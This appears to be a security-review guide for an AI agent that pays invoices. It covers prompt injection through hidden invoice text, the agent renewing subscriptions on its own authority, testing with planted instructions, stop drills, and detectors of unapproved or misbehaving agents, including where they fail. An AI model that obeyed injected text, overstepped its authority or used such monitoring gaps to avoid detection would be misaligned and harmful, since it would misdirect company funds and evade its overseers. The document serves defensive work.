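OpenAI recommends recording each agent's owner, its business purpose, what it can access and what it can do. The owner should be someone responsible for the work the agent does. For example, the head of accounts payable can say whether paying invoices includes renewing a subscription, but a server administrator probably can't.

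The register entry also states what the agent may not do. If it said only "process invoices", someone could argue that the task included the renewal.

For the fourth step, the team should list everything the agent's credentials allow, even if the normal workflow never uses it. If a credential can both make payments and add new suppliers, the list needs an entry for each. In this example, suppliers can't edit the supplier register. If they could, the register would also be a source of outside text.

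### Paths and boundaries

| Path | Boundary | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice gives the agent a different bank account | The payment service pays only the account in the supplier register, which the agent can't edit | A fraudster persuades an employee to change the register |
| The agent pays to renew a subscription | The payment service requires an approved invoice and an open purchase order | An old purchase order also covers the renewal |
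| The agent accepts a renewal offer by email | The mail gateway allows only fixed message templates | The contract renews automatically unless someone cancels it |
| Hidden text makes the agent email one supplier's prices to another | The same templates, which have no free text | The agent misfiles a document internally |
| The agent pays again after an error message | The payment service rejects a repeated invoice number | The supplier sends a duplicate with a new number |

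The third path is easy to miss because an email accepting an offer may commit the company before any money moves. Protecting only the payment service would leave this path open.

The old purchase order weakens the second boundary. The company can fix this by closing each subscription's purchase order when the contract term ends.

The blast radius also depends on how quickly someone notices a failure. Suppose the payment service has a daily cap of £20,000 and its purchase-order check stops working. If accounts staff check payments once a week, five working days of wrong payments could cost £100,000. Checking daily reduces the potential loss to about £20,000.

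### Testing the threat model

OpenAI advises testing normal use and realistic failures, and keeping evidence of what the agent attempted and what happened. The team should record attempts and outcomes separately, because a blocked attempt and a completed payment need different responses.

To test how the agent handles **hostile content**, the team can copy real invoices, replace the details with those of a dummy supplier, and connect the agent to a test version of the payment service. In some copies, the team hides a harmless instruction to use a dummy bank account. The rest of the document should look like an ordinary invoice so that the agent has a reason to process it.

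Even if none of 30 such invoices succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10% (three divided by the number of tests). The team therefore also needs to test the boundary without the model. A tester uses the agent's credential to send forbidden requests directly to the test payment service, such as a payment with no purchase order or one to an unknown account. A fixed rule should refuse the same request every time, so a few attempts at each variation are informative.

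The team needs to test for the unauthorised renewal without simulating an attack, by putting a realistic expiry notice in the inbox and watching what the agent does. If the agent tries to renew and the payment service refuses, the boundary has worked, but the agent's instructions may need changing.

OpenAI also wants security teams to test combinations of tools. The invoice agent has two sources of outside text, two sources of sensitive data and two ways to act, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of one from each. Another 2 × 2 = 4 go directly from outside text to an action, for a total of 12, which is few enough to test each one.

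### Practising a stop

OpenAI recommends several drills, including one for a compromised tool and one for an attempted transfer of sensitive data. For the invoice agent, the team could queue twenty test payments and trigger an alert after the fifth. The on-call analyst would then have to respond using only the written instructions.

The team times how long the analyst takes to notice the alert, stop the agent and revoke its credentials. An hour later, the team checks whether any of the remaining fifteen payments went through anyway.

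The drill should include restarting the agent, and the company should document in advance what has to happen before the agent resumes work. OpenAI's response plan has four stages (stop, contain, recover and learn). Accounts staff should also pay a few invoices by hand while the agent is off. If they no longer know how, managers may hesitate to stop the agent in a real incident.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) also recommends a channel for reports from outside the organisation. A supplier who receives a strange email from the agent should be able to find out where to report it.

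### The decision

The company approves the invoice agent for 90 days on these conditions:

- It pays only approved invoices that match an open purchase order, up to £5,000 each and £20,000 a day.
- It sends suppliers only the fixed messages.
- It forwards renewal notices to the employee responsible for the contract.
- Accounts staff check its payments every day.
- The boundary tests and the stop drill succeed before it handles real money.

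The company does not authorize the agent to renew anything, however small the amount. The head of accounts payable signs the decision and accepts the remaining risks listed in the paths table.

The 90-day limit follows OpenAI's preference for temporary grants over permanent ones. If the tests and daily checks go well, the owner can ask for a higher payment limit.

If a company's payment service can't check purchase orders, the agent should prepare payments and an employee should release them. This is weaker than a check by the service because people often approve actions they should refuse, so the employee should see the purchase order next to the payment.

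### What reopens the review

| Change | Example | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A browser for downloading invoices from supplier websites | The agent could click "renew" |
| Data source | The company's contracts folder | More text from outsiders, and confidential terms to leak |
| Action | An update lets the accounting connector edit suppliers | Hidden text could change a bank account |
| Autonomy | The limit per payment rises from £5,000 to £20,000 | One mistake can cost four times as much |
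| Runtime | The agent moves to a provider's platform | The old network limits and logs may no longer apply |

The team can restart at the first step the change affects. Adding a browser means returning to step 3, because web pages are a new input, while raising the payment limit means redoing the paths and every step after them. If the model changes, the team should at least rerun the tests.

An agent's tools can change without anyone at the company deciding to change them. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains a write action in an update, and advises blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it. An automatic daily comparison between the agent's tools and the approved list would catch additions that the supplier doesn't announce.

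### When a provider runs the agent

The last row of that table moves some of the work to another company. OpenAI divides responsibility roughly as follows:

| | Company runs the agent | Provider runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model service | Provider | Provider |
| The agent's software and infrastructure | Company | Provider, including separation between customers |
| Who may use the agent | Company | Company |
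| Data and applications it may reach | Company | Company |
| When an action needs approval | Company | Company |
| Credentials | Company | Provider protects those it stores; company limits what they allow |

Mixed arrangements are common. A provider's agent may reach internal systems through a connector on the company's network. OpenAI says companies remain responsible for the connectors they manage.

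OpenAI sells agent platforms, so it has an interest in how responsibility is divided. It says only that responsibility "often shifts" to the provider, so the contract should specify who is responsible for what. The company deploying the agent should also ask which logs it can obtain, how quickly it can stop a task, and whether the provider will announce changes to the model or harness.

If the invoice agent moves to a provider, the payment rules still work because they are in the company's own payment service. The email limit might stop working if the provider's platform sends the messages, because they may not pass through the company's mail gateway.

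### Agents nobody approved

The review covers only agents the security team knows about. An employee can now install a coding agent or write a small one without asking anybody. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies.

AI agents running on a computer are hard to recognise by behaviour, because a typical one stays connected to an online service and runs commands, as many ordinary developer tools do. Canale and Soulis built an open-source Windows program, Agent Detector, that also checks whether the service is a known AI provider. It looks at installed software and configuration files too, but doesn't read prompts or documents.

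The detector was tested on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, and every test was repeated five times. Three of the harmless workloads were copies of the test agents that connected to a non-AI service instead of an AI one. In the table, a program counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in most runs.

| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
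|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Script runtime that has a web connection and runs commands | 9 | 4 |
| Any program that has a web connection and runs commands | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three copies. The list of names missed the test agents because they weren't commercial products, though it did match commercial agents installed on the workstation.

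Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it detects agents. Canale and Soulis corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same tests, and it caught two of the agents in only three of five runs. The tests covered only 12 agents, so the true detection rate could be as low as 74%. In the tests, the program scanned seconds after each agent started, but a company would run it hourly.

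The delay matters because many AI providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites. Agent Detector can identify these providers only while Windows has the provider's domain name cached, which lasted at most five minutes in the tests. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that had kept one connection open for longer than that.

Of 40 scans run at random times, 15 (38%) detected an agent that connected only intermittently. If scans ran hourly and were independent, at least one would detect an agent working an eight-hour day about 98% of the time (1 − 0.625^8). An employee who used the agent for an hour would face only one scan and would probably go undetected. These figures apply to a provider with its own addresses, and detection rates would be lower for a provider that shares addresses. The detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual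 machine, and one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary.

Unapproved agents can also leave behind scripts and tool servers, some of which may create more. Canale and Soulis show with a simple model that the total grows without limit if these leftovers multiply faster than the company removes them. For example, if one in ten is an agent and each agent creates one new item a month, the company has to remove more than 10% of the total every month. The 10% is illustrative, because they know of no measurement of how fast such items multiply.

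When Agent Detector finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything, because blocking could push people towards less visible tools. This is reasonable when an agent is first found, but an agent with access to payments or customer records should stop until someone has reviewed it. The security team can then add the agent to the inventory, offer an approved alternative or remove it.

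### Detection in daily use

Approved agents need monitoring as well. Zhang and colleagues argue that companies should expect security failures in these systems as part of normal operation and prepare to detect them. One way they recommend to detect injected instructions is to check tool results for unexpected content. In the invoice agent, a full sentence in a bank-account field should raise an alert.

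*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection system that has run at Uber for more than ten months. It covers over 7,200 computers and processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Every hour, a program on each computer reads the logs of coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, and reconstructs what the user asked for, how the agent reasoned and which tools it called. One model dismisses clearly harmless sessions. A second investigates the rest and can look up a tool's source code, known attacks and company policies.

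| Test | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ADR-Bench, which the team built | 28 of 42 | 0 of 260 |
| AgentDojo | 38 of 38 | 3 of 55 |

Three other detectors caught between 8 and 17 of the attacks in ADR-Bench and raised 30 to 40 false alarms. ADR was weakest on abuse of permissions, where it caught one attack in five. This category is closest to the invoice agent's renewal, in which the agent uses access it already has. Sending every session to the second model raised the overall detection rate to about 80%, but also produced two false alarms and cost 29% more.

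In production, analysts judged 34% of ADR's alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were real but harmless, mostly from Uber's own security testers. This is compatible with the benchmark result of zero false alarms in 260 tasks, because the true rate could still be about 1.2%, which would mean around 115 false alarms a day at 10,000 daily sessions. Li and colleagues say many of the false alarms were complicated sessions that the system escalated out of caution. They don't report how many real attacks it missed in production, which would be hard to know.

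The most common real problem was employees' agents sending passwords and other credentials outside the company. Analysts couldn't keep up with these alerts, and by the time one arrived, the credential had often already left. Uber therefore added a simple pattern check that can block a prompt before it reaches the model. Of the 212 credentials this check flagged, 206 were real.

A company that monitors an invoice agent this way should expect the same delay. Hourly log reviews might reveal a wrong payment only after the money has gone, so they can't replace the rules in the payment service.

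Monitoring also collects a lot of information about employees. Uber keeps the records for 13 months, allows only security staff to access them and removes secrets where it can. Its legal and privacy teams reviewed the system before deployment.

### Guidance from NIST and CAISI

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence", which explains why newer NIST documents refer to "SI agents".

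During 2026, the two bodies issued several documents on agents:

- In January, NIST (2026) asked for comments on agent security, to inform future voluntary guidelines. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, found wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents also wanted practical guidance on implementation.
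- In October, CAISSI and two other agencies published the *Key Practices*, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued a NIST blog series on agent identity and authorisation.
- In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. Comments are open until 18 December.

NIST is also preparing versions of its general security controls for particular kinds of AI system, and its proposed list includes single agents and groups of agents. NIST says organisations may adopt "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as suit them.

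None of this creates a legal duty for a private company, although a customer's contract or a regulator could require it to follow a particular document.

The *Key Practices* are the most useful of these for the review because they cover limited access, approved network destinations, shutdown mechanisms and drills. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test sandboxes. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but NIST, NSA and CISA say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

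The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions, so the invoice agent's renewal could count. A payment caused by hidden text in an invoice would not count, because the agencies treat an attacker's injected instruction as an instruction.

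OpenAI's definition covers both, since it includes any failure or misuse that creates, or could plausibly create, an unauthorised effect. A company that uses the federal definition for its incident records should add a category for injected instructions, or those attacks will be missing from the count.
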